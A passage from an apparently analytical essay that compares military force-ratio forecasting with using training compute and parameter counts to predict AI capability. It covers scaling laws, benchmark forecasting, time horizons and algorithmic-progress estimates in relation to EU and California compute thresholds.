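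The Iraqi city of Mosul had fallen in a similar way in June 2014. Officially, it had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police. Reuters later reported that at most 10,000 were present, against an attacking force of perhaps 1,500 from Islamic State. Even by the lower count, the defenders outnumbered the attackers, but they fled.

Russia had about 900,000 people in its armed forces when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukraine had about 200,000. Russia's military budget was around ten times Ukraine's. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. North of the city, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1, according to a later study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. That is four times the ratio in the 3:1 rule, but the attack failed, and by early April Russia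 had withdrawn from the whole area.

Many Russian soldiers learned of the invasion only a day or so beforehand. Their commanders expected little resistance and sent them down the main roads in long columns, which outran their supplies. Ukraine had moved many of its aircraft and air defences before the first missiles hit their bases. The national totals also didn't reflect the forces in the field. Russia invaded with fewer than 200,000 soldiers, about as many as Ukraine had in its regular forces, and spread them over several fronts.

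### The Gulf War

In 1991 most forecasters correctly predicted who would win the Gulf War but badly misjudged how many Americans would die. Before an American-led coalition attacked the Iraqi army occupying Kuwait, US intelligence estimated that Iraq had about 540,000 soldiers and more than 4,000 tanks in the area, probably overstating the number of soldiers by about 200,000. Congress's debate over whether to authorise the war was largely about how many Americans would die.

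Academics, officials and generals gave Congress casualty estimates based on computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgement. Biddle later compared them with the actual casualties. The closest estimate was more than twice the actual number, and the next best was six times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were off by a factor of over 200. By Biddle's figures, the coalition lost about 240 killed out of 795,000 troops, or one in 3,300.

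Forecasters had to guess how effective each side's soldiers would be, because weapon counts did not measure this. Most assumed that Iraqi troops would use their equipment fairly well.

Biddle studied a battle at a map line called 73 Easting, where a small American armoured force destroyed most of an Iraqi brigade and lost almost nothing. The Iraqis had good Soviet tanks and prepared positions. But they had piled sand in front of many tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells, and they showed the gunners where to aim. The Iraqis also had not posted scouts far enough forward to give warning.

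When researchers reran the battle in a computer simulation without these mistakes, American losses rose sharply. Losses also rose when they removed the Americans' heat-sensing gunsights. Biddle concluded that skill and technology had each increased the other's effect. The five weeks of bombing before the ground attack may also explain the outcome, and a simulation of one tank battle could not rule this out because it could not show how the bombing had affected Iraqi morale.

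### Force employment

In *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (The Dupuy Institute, 2016), the historian Shawn Woodford explains that Biddle divided earlier theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment (how an army uses what it has, including its doctrine, tactics and training). Biddle found that none had been proven. Nobody had found good empirical support for the 3:1 rule or Lanchester's equations.

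Biddle's own explanation begins with firepower. By 1914, machine guns and artillery were so deadly that soldiers who crossed open ground in large groups were likely to die. Later weapons made this true at longer distances. An army therefore has to move and fight without being seen and hit. Biddle calls the solution that armies had worked out by 1918 the "modern system".

Attackers using this system advance in small, dispersed groups from one piece of cover to the next. While one group moves, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, protecting one another from the weapons most dangerous to each. Defenders hide their positions, spread them several miles deep and hold back reserves. An attacker who breaks through the first line then runs into a second, and the defender has time to bring up more troops.

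If this is right, extra weapons help only an army that can keep its forces alive long enough to use them. A badly trained army with twice the tanks may lose twice as many. New weapons should be devastating against an army that has not mastered the system, as in Kuwait, but should change little between two armies that have, because both know how to limit their exposure.

Many armies never master it. Small groups need junior leaders who can act without orders, and an autocrat may fear that such officers will stage a coup. Defending in depth also means giving up some ground at first, which is hard for a government to accept when people live there.

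Biddle tested the theory on the Gulf War and on two earlier battles whose results neither numbers nor technology would have predicted. In March 1918 the armies on the western front were nearly equal in size, there were few tanks, and trenches had stopped almost every attack for three years. The Germans broke through anyway and advanced about 40 miles. They were using the new methods, and the British had put too many troops near the front line.

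In Operation Goodwood, an attack in Normandy in July 1944, the British had more than 1,000 tanks and about 2,000 bombers to clear the way. They gained about seven miles and lost the use of more than 300 tanks. The German defences were deep and well hidden, and the British tanks went ahead without enough infantry.

*Military Power* (2005), a review of Biddle's book, describes his theory as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. That is a more modest claim than saying numbers do not matter. It also covers only land battles between organised armies, the one kind of fighting Biddle set out to explain. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked whether Biddle had a theory of battle or a theory of war.

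Biddle's coding is easier to criticize, because someone has to judge whether an army used the modern system, usually from accounts by people who knew who had won. Historians look harder for mistakes in a defeated army, though the winners may have made just as many. The large databases of wars and battles do not record how well troops used cover or reserves, so Biddle's statistical tests had to rely on indirect signs. The three detailed case studies measured force employment much more directly, but three battles is a very small sample.

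The Dupuy Institute notes that Biddle also admitted that forecasts based on force employment had a "poor" record. Those forecasts relied on subjective judgements of tactics, morale and leadership, and Biddle defined force employment more precisely to improve on them. Forecasters using his definition must still assess skills that an army may not show until it fights.

### Where numbers did decide

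Germany won the campaign of 1940 but lost the war. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000. German units often fought very well in the last two years of the war, but they could not replace their losses as fast as their enemies. In the American Civil War, the South won many early battles but lost to a North with more than twice as many people and most of the country's factories.

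The Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939. Finnish troops stopped the first attacks and inflicted enormous losses, and the war is often cited as an example of a small army humiliating a large one. But the Soviet commanders brought in more soldiers and guns, reorganised, and broke through in February 1940. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory in March.

The longer a war lasts, the more time the larger side has to learn from its mistakes and replace its losses. This happened in Ukraine too, where the war became one of attrition after Russia gave up on taking Kyiv, and both sides worried constantly about their supplies of shells, drones and soldiers. The weaker side tended to win the long wars that Arreguín-Toft studied, but in many of them the stronger side, unlike Germany in 1944, could withdraw without risking its own survival.

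The statistics probably also understate how much material strength matters, because states avoid wars they expect to lose. Suppose there are 100 disputes. In 60 of them, one side is far stronger and would win a war 90% of the time. In the other 40, the two sides are nearly equal, and the slightly stronger one would win 55% of the time. If every dispute led to war, the stronger side would win 54 + 22 = 76 of them. Now suppose that in 50 of the 60 lopsided disputes, the weaker state gives in without fighting. The stronger side then wins 9 + 22 = 31 of the remaining 50 wars, or 62%. Strength affects the outcome of a war as much as before, but a researcher who looks only at wars will find a weaker connection between strength and victory.

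Real states do sometimes give in to stronger ones, as Czechoslovakia did when it let German troops march in without a battle in March 1939, and Denmark did when it surrendered within hours in April 1940. The states that choose to fight much stronger opponents may also have advantages that weapon counts leave out, such as mountains or a powerful ally, which would lower the stronger side's success rate further.

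Famous cases give an even more distorted picture, because people remember wars that surprised them. Writers on the subject often cite France in 1940 and Kyiv in 2022, but they rarely mention the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, where the much larger force won within days, as expected. A list of upsets can show that a large advantage in weapons does not guarantee victory, but it cannot show how often such an advantage fails.

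### What a count is worth before a war

Based on the whole period since 1800, a forecaster who knew only that one side passed Arreguín-Toft's five-to-one test should have given that side about a 70% chance of winning. For a war in the second half of the twentieth century, the estimate should have been closer to 50%. A count is very little help in predicting the winner when the two sides are nearly equal. Even for lopsided wars, it can't be used to tell which ones the weaker side will do well in, and in 1991 it was a very poor predictor of losses.

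Mearsheimer, who relied on force ratios in the argument over NATO, wrote in 1983 that many important campaigns cannot be explained by comparing the number of forces on each side. But he also wrote, in a passage that Arreguín-Toft quotes, that an overwhelming advantage was "very likely to portend a decisive victory". The results since 1950 suggest that "very likely" was too strong for guerrilla wars, though it may still hold for wars between regular armies.

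RAND's *Measuring National Power*, a study written to help intelligence agencies judge possible rivals, calls assessments based on visible military indicators important but "still incomplete and perhaps misleading". It is hard to find something better to add to them. In 1967, American analysts considered more than the numbers and correctly expected Israel to win. Many analysts did the same in 2022 but expected too much of the Russian army, partly because they believed that more than a decade of reforms had made it far more skilled than it was.

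## What can compute and parameter counts predict?

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so regulators can have this figure before any test results. Under the right conditions, compute predicts a model's pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts unseen text) very accurately. It predicts scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) much less accurately. Most forecasts of how a model will do at real tasks, including dangerous ones, start from benchmark scores and add further guesses.

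### Pretraining loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

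Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to see how loss depends on size and data. They fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly each extra loss shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

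In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the formula fitted them badly with the published constants. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded the results. The published constants implied that the best ratio for a large model was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants and Hoffmann's other two methods give about 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

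Take the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP:

Size penalty: 482 / (70 × 10^9)^0.348 ≈ 0.08

Data penalty: 2,085 / (15 × 10^12)^0.366 ≈ 0.03

L ≈ 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 1.93

For the model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the same steps give a loss of 1.89. The larger model takes six times as much compute to train and, unlike the smaller one, exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, yet its loss is only 2% lower. It typically gives the right token a probability of 15.1% instead of 14.5%, and the formula doesn't show whether that difference matters.

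Both models are also far larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the original data and found that it described the data well overall, but that its forecasts worsened as the gap in compute between the small models and the predicted ones grew.

A developer that controls every detail of training can make better predictions. Shortly after it began training GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss with a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was highly accurate.

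OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4 and measured every loss on the same text, a collection of its own code. A regulator comparing two companies' models would have neither a shared training method nor a shared test text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results on a task. This problem also affects proposals to use loss itself as a regulatory measure.

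### From loss to benchmark scores

Forecasters often work in two steps, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain. They predict the loss from compute, and then predict the score from the loss, usually with an S-shaped curve:

Score = d + a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

Here d is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can add to it, L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway up the curve, and b sets how steep the curve is.

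Suppose a four-option test has d = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1.91 and b = 100. The 70-billion-parameter model, with a loss of 1.93, would score 34%. The 405-billion-parameter model, with a loss of 1.89, would score 91%. On an easier test with L₀ = 2.1, both would score nearly 100%. The same 2% fall in loss can therefore produce a 57-point gain or almost none, depending on where the test's curve is steep. A forecaster can't locate the steep part from small models that all score 25%.

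In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer has ten digits and the grader accepts only a perfect one, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will pass about 0.1% of the time. The pass rate rises to about 3% at 70% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. With partial credit for each digit, the same model would seem to improve steadily.

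Schaeffer's argument explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Lourie and colleagues cite work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly under other measures, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. The dispute matters less to a regulator than to a scientist. A program with one wrong line may not run, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to test whether a model can write working attack software. The jump is then real for practical purposes, even if a smoother measure would have given some warning.

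Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) describe another difficulty with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct text, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the particular wrong answers offered. Suppose a small model assigns 20% to the right answer and 15% to the most probable wrong one, so it answers correctly. If a larger model assigns them 30% and 35%, it is better at predicting the correct text but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

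Lourie and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) on which benchmark scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. Results could also depend on how the test was set up. On a test of common-sense questions, scores improved steadily for one research group's models but went up and down for another's, partly because the groups had offered different numbers of answer choices.

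Scale may still help on most tasks despite the 39% figure. The models in the study were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and many may have been too weak for the harder tests. Lourie and colleagues also required a close fit to a simple curve, so a task on which large models suddenly became excellent counted as unpredictable. The study is still good evidence that a forecaster can't assume a smooth trend for a task nobody has checked.

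OpenAI's other forecast for GPT-4 had a similar limit. The company used results from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. But the method only works on problems that every small model can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't forecast abilities that small models never show, which are the ones a regulator would most want to know about in advance.

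On a task called Hindsight Neglect, even the direction of the trend was misleading. Earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes about 100 existing models instead of training new ones, to avoid some of these problems. It reduces their scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying factors of general ability. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into those factors, but results on harder tasks rose with the factors along smooth S-curves, including on some tasks that other researchers had called emergent. Scores on simple tests therefore predict scores on difficult ones better than compute does, but scores on simple tests are only available once someone has trained the model, or smaller ones from the same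 family.

### The trend across models and the spread around it

Across many developers' models, benchmark scores clearly rise with training compute. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that models below 10^24 FLOP mostly did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. Both trends left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies had a good estimate of their compute.

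Gains in percentage points have to shrink as scores approach 100%. To avoid this problem, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a capability index that puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-curve as the model's capability increases beyond that point. They estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, all at once, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

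Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, even though Ho and colleagues did not use compute to build the index. To estimate the slope, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same methods and data. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points, close to the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97). But ten times the compute added 0.46 points in the Llama 2 family and only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

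Scores vary widely among models with similar compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. Differences between companies and between individual models accounted for most of the rest.

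Ten times the compute still multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. But after adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times the compute to match one at the 90th. Given the fitted slope, two models with equal compute from the same company and period could score about 65% and 35%. The factor of 41 is also much larger than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

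Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the most advanced models' performance to compute. This figure is not comparable with the 32% because it comes from breaking down the score of the best model in each period. In the latest period that model is GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has never published how much compute it took. The result supports the claim that record scores have needed very large training runs, but it does not show that compute can rank the leading models by ability. Ranking them is harder because their compute differs less.

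Compute may predict the highest score a model could reach better than it predicts a typical model's score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 model versions, including many that different groups had post-trained from the same original model. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models would fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 42% on GPQA, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 83% on an instruction-following test.

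These ceilings rose steadily with compute, although models' scores before post-training often did not. Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceilings to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising over time.

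Knowing the compute helped less than these results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared their curves with a flat line, which sets the same ceiling at every level of compute. On newer models, the curves' average error in coverage was 2.2 percentage points and the flat line's was 3.6. By another measure, which also penalises a line for being higher than necessary, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth. The ceilings mostly describe models whose parameters anyone can download, so a company with better private methods could exceed them.

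### Longer tasks and dangerous ones

Exam questions are a poor test of whether a model can complete the many steps that real work usually takes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the length of software task that a model can complete. It sets each task's length by timing skilled people on it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

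*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple reason why this length could grow quickly while a model improves only gradually. If a task has n steps and the model fails each with probability ε, its chance of completing all of them is (1 − ε)^n. Setting that to 50% gives:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

A model that fails 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. If it fails only 0.1% of steps, it can do the same for a task of about 693 steps, though the improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps. This assumes that failures are independent and that any failure ruins the whole task, but real systems can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

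In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared time horizon with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated that time horizon grows in proportion to compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

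That is a far closer fit than Mertens and colleagues found, mainly because the method is the same within each family. The sample is small, with only 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of testing the models on METR's tasks, and they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text.

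The capability index gives a rough check, since Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Their conversion formula and the slopes for the three Llama families together imply that ten times the compute would make the time horizon between 2.8 and 5.5 times as long. The low end comes from Llama 3.1, one of the two families that Whitfill and colleagues used.

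The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A steady trend in task length can hide large differences in how much a model has improved.

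Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and software. Using it to forecast whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon means assuming that this ability rises with general capability. It may well, but individual skills can depart from the average. Epoch AI found that the typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with Epoch's capability index, but the lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on that benchmark. These correlations are inflated because the index includes the benchmarks it is compared with.

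The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes AI abilities as "jagged" because systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An estimate based on training compute cannot settle a question that remains open after testing the finished model.

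How a model tends to behave is separate from what it can do. Hoffmann and colleagues used software to rate the toxicity of 25,000 pieces of text from each of two models. The model with the lower loss, meaning it predicted text better, had an average score of 0.087, almost the same as the other model's 0.081.

### Parameter counts

Parameter counts are easier to find than compute, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. They are a worse guide to ability because they leave out the training data. The table shows the loss that the corrected formula predicts for five models. The smallest is the European Commission's example of a 600-million-parameter model with an unusually large dataset.

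| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.93 |
| Commission's example | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.27 |

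Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on more than seven times as much text. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Llama 2 scored about 70% and Llama 3 about 80%. Parameter count alone can't predict this difference. Llama 3 did use more training compute, though better data and methods also contributed to the gain.

A smaller model can even outperform a larger one. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind built Chinchilla to test their theory that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and used roughly the same compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared, although that model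 had used nearly 50% more compute. Compute is a better measure than size, but it can also mislead if a developer uses it inefficiently.

A ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. A company expecting many users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, so many recent models have far higher ratios. The token count includes repeats, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so a developer can raise it by training on the same text more than once.

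The Commission's 600-million-parameter example illustrates the limits of this strategy. According to the formula, the size penalty alone would keep the model's loss above 2.24 no matter how much text it was trained on. Training a model with about 33 billion parameters on 660 billion tokens would use the same compute and give a loss of about 2.02. The exact figures are uncertain because the formula was not fitted to such extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, but judging the small model by its compute probably overstates its ability.

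The best scores that small models can reach have risen quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimated the top scores that 13-billion-parameter models could be expected to reach at the beginning and end of their data, which run to March 2026. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge. Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro. Parameter count therefore still helps predict how much a model can know, but it is a very weak guide to how well it can do mathematics.

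Many recent models also have two parameter counts. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller count gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold for systemic risk. Using the total by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

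The active parameter count determines the computation per token, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs. A larger total also gives the model more room to store what it has learned. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would take about as much compute to train on the same text as this one but would probably be weaker, and a dense model with 671 billion would take about 18 times as much.

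A model's performance also depends on numerical precision, which the parameter count doesn't reflect. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the model slightly worse, and can make it much worse if the rounding goes too far. Precision during training matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues got clearly better results from a 680-million-parameter model when they kept a more precise copy of its parameters and changed the procedure for adjusting them.

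The EU's AI Act uses parameter count as an indicator in two places, an annex and a recital. The annex lists it first among the criteria the European Commission considers when designating a model as posing systemic risk, ahead of data, compute, benchmark results and numbers of users. The recital's figure of a billion parameters can conflict with the Commission's own indicator of 10^23 FLOP. The 600-million-parameter example exceeds the compute indicator despite having too few parameters for the recital, and the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example has enough parameters but was trained with too little compute.

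## How quickly does the same compute buy more capability?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same amount of compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives this as an example of algorithmic progress, which researchers measure as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a certain score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10^24 today, the compute-equivalent gain is three, because the new methods help as much as tripling the compute would have. The measure also includes gains from better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

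A legal threshold is a fixed number of operations, so each gain in efficiency lets developers build more capable models without crossing it. How much this matters depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate differ greatly.

### An eight-month halving

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho, the lead author, later led the work on the capability index too. The 2024 study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or new test results on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Newer models had better methods but also far more compute, so the researchers needed a way to separate the two. They added time to Hoffmann's loss formula:

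L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each training token more effective. The equation omits the constant E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Suppose that after a year each parameter and each token is as effective as 1.64 old ones. Compute is proportional to N × D, so matching the old result now takes 1 / (1.64 × 1.64), or about 1/2.7, of the compute.

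They found almost exactly that rate. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a 1.8- to 6.3-fold reduction each year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

The central estimate, extended over nine years, implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period, so scaling contributed more than better methods did. But Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large from better methods between any two models in their data. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Ho later acknowledged a critic's argument that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine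 times slower.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The capability index gives a faster rate. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to a model's score on it, and Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone added about 0.30 points a year at the frontier. That yearly gain is equivalent to 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77 orders of magnitude of compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six (10^0.77) each year. The factor was 4 when they used the slope from the Llama 2 family and 20 when they used Llama 3.1, and the uncertainty ranged from 1 to 50.

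Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got an even higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, Scher tracked how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach it fell over time. A weighted average of the trends gave a fall of about 60-fold a year, but his median was 16-fold and his overall guess was 20-fold. Each trend is based on a handful of models, so a single release can distort it. For example, GPT-5 roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, if it continued for a year.

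Controlled experiments have produced much lower figures. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 1.57 a year, or 15 over the six years. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a similar reduction, by a factor of 1.6 a year, with data and model size held fixed.

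These experiments probably understate progress in large models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and scored the models on fairly easy questions. They also left out post-training and synthetic data. On the other hand, careful data selection may matter more for small models, which have less capacity to store their training data.

In February 2026 Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess was 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

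### Gains that grow with scale

The yearly rates above all rest on the assumption that a better method is equally useful at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, then replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to transformers from an earlier design called the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

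They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better balance of parameters and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

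Efficiency has improved about 2.1 times a year, and most of the gain comes from two changes whose value rises with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was only about 20 times. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new inventions may therefore have come from developers using increasing compute on a design from 2017.

The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Legislators chose the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds when the leading models were already transformers, so the long-run rate, which includes the gain over LSTMs, may exaggerate how quickly those thresholds go out of date.

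Algorithmic gains that depend on scale also favour large developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to use it. In that case, capabilities would spread to small developers more slowly than a single halving time suggests.

The evidence for this is limited, though. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than designs whose benefits appear only at large scale.

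### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halves every eight months. Two years contain three halvings, so the same capability will then take:

10^26 × (1/2)^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could build such a model with an eighth of the compute at which California's law applies. After about 27 months, the requirement would fall below Europe's 10^25 as well. Other estimates give very different results:

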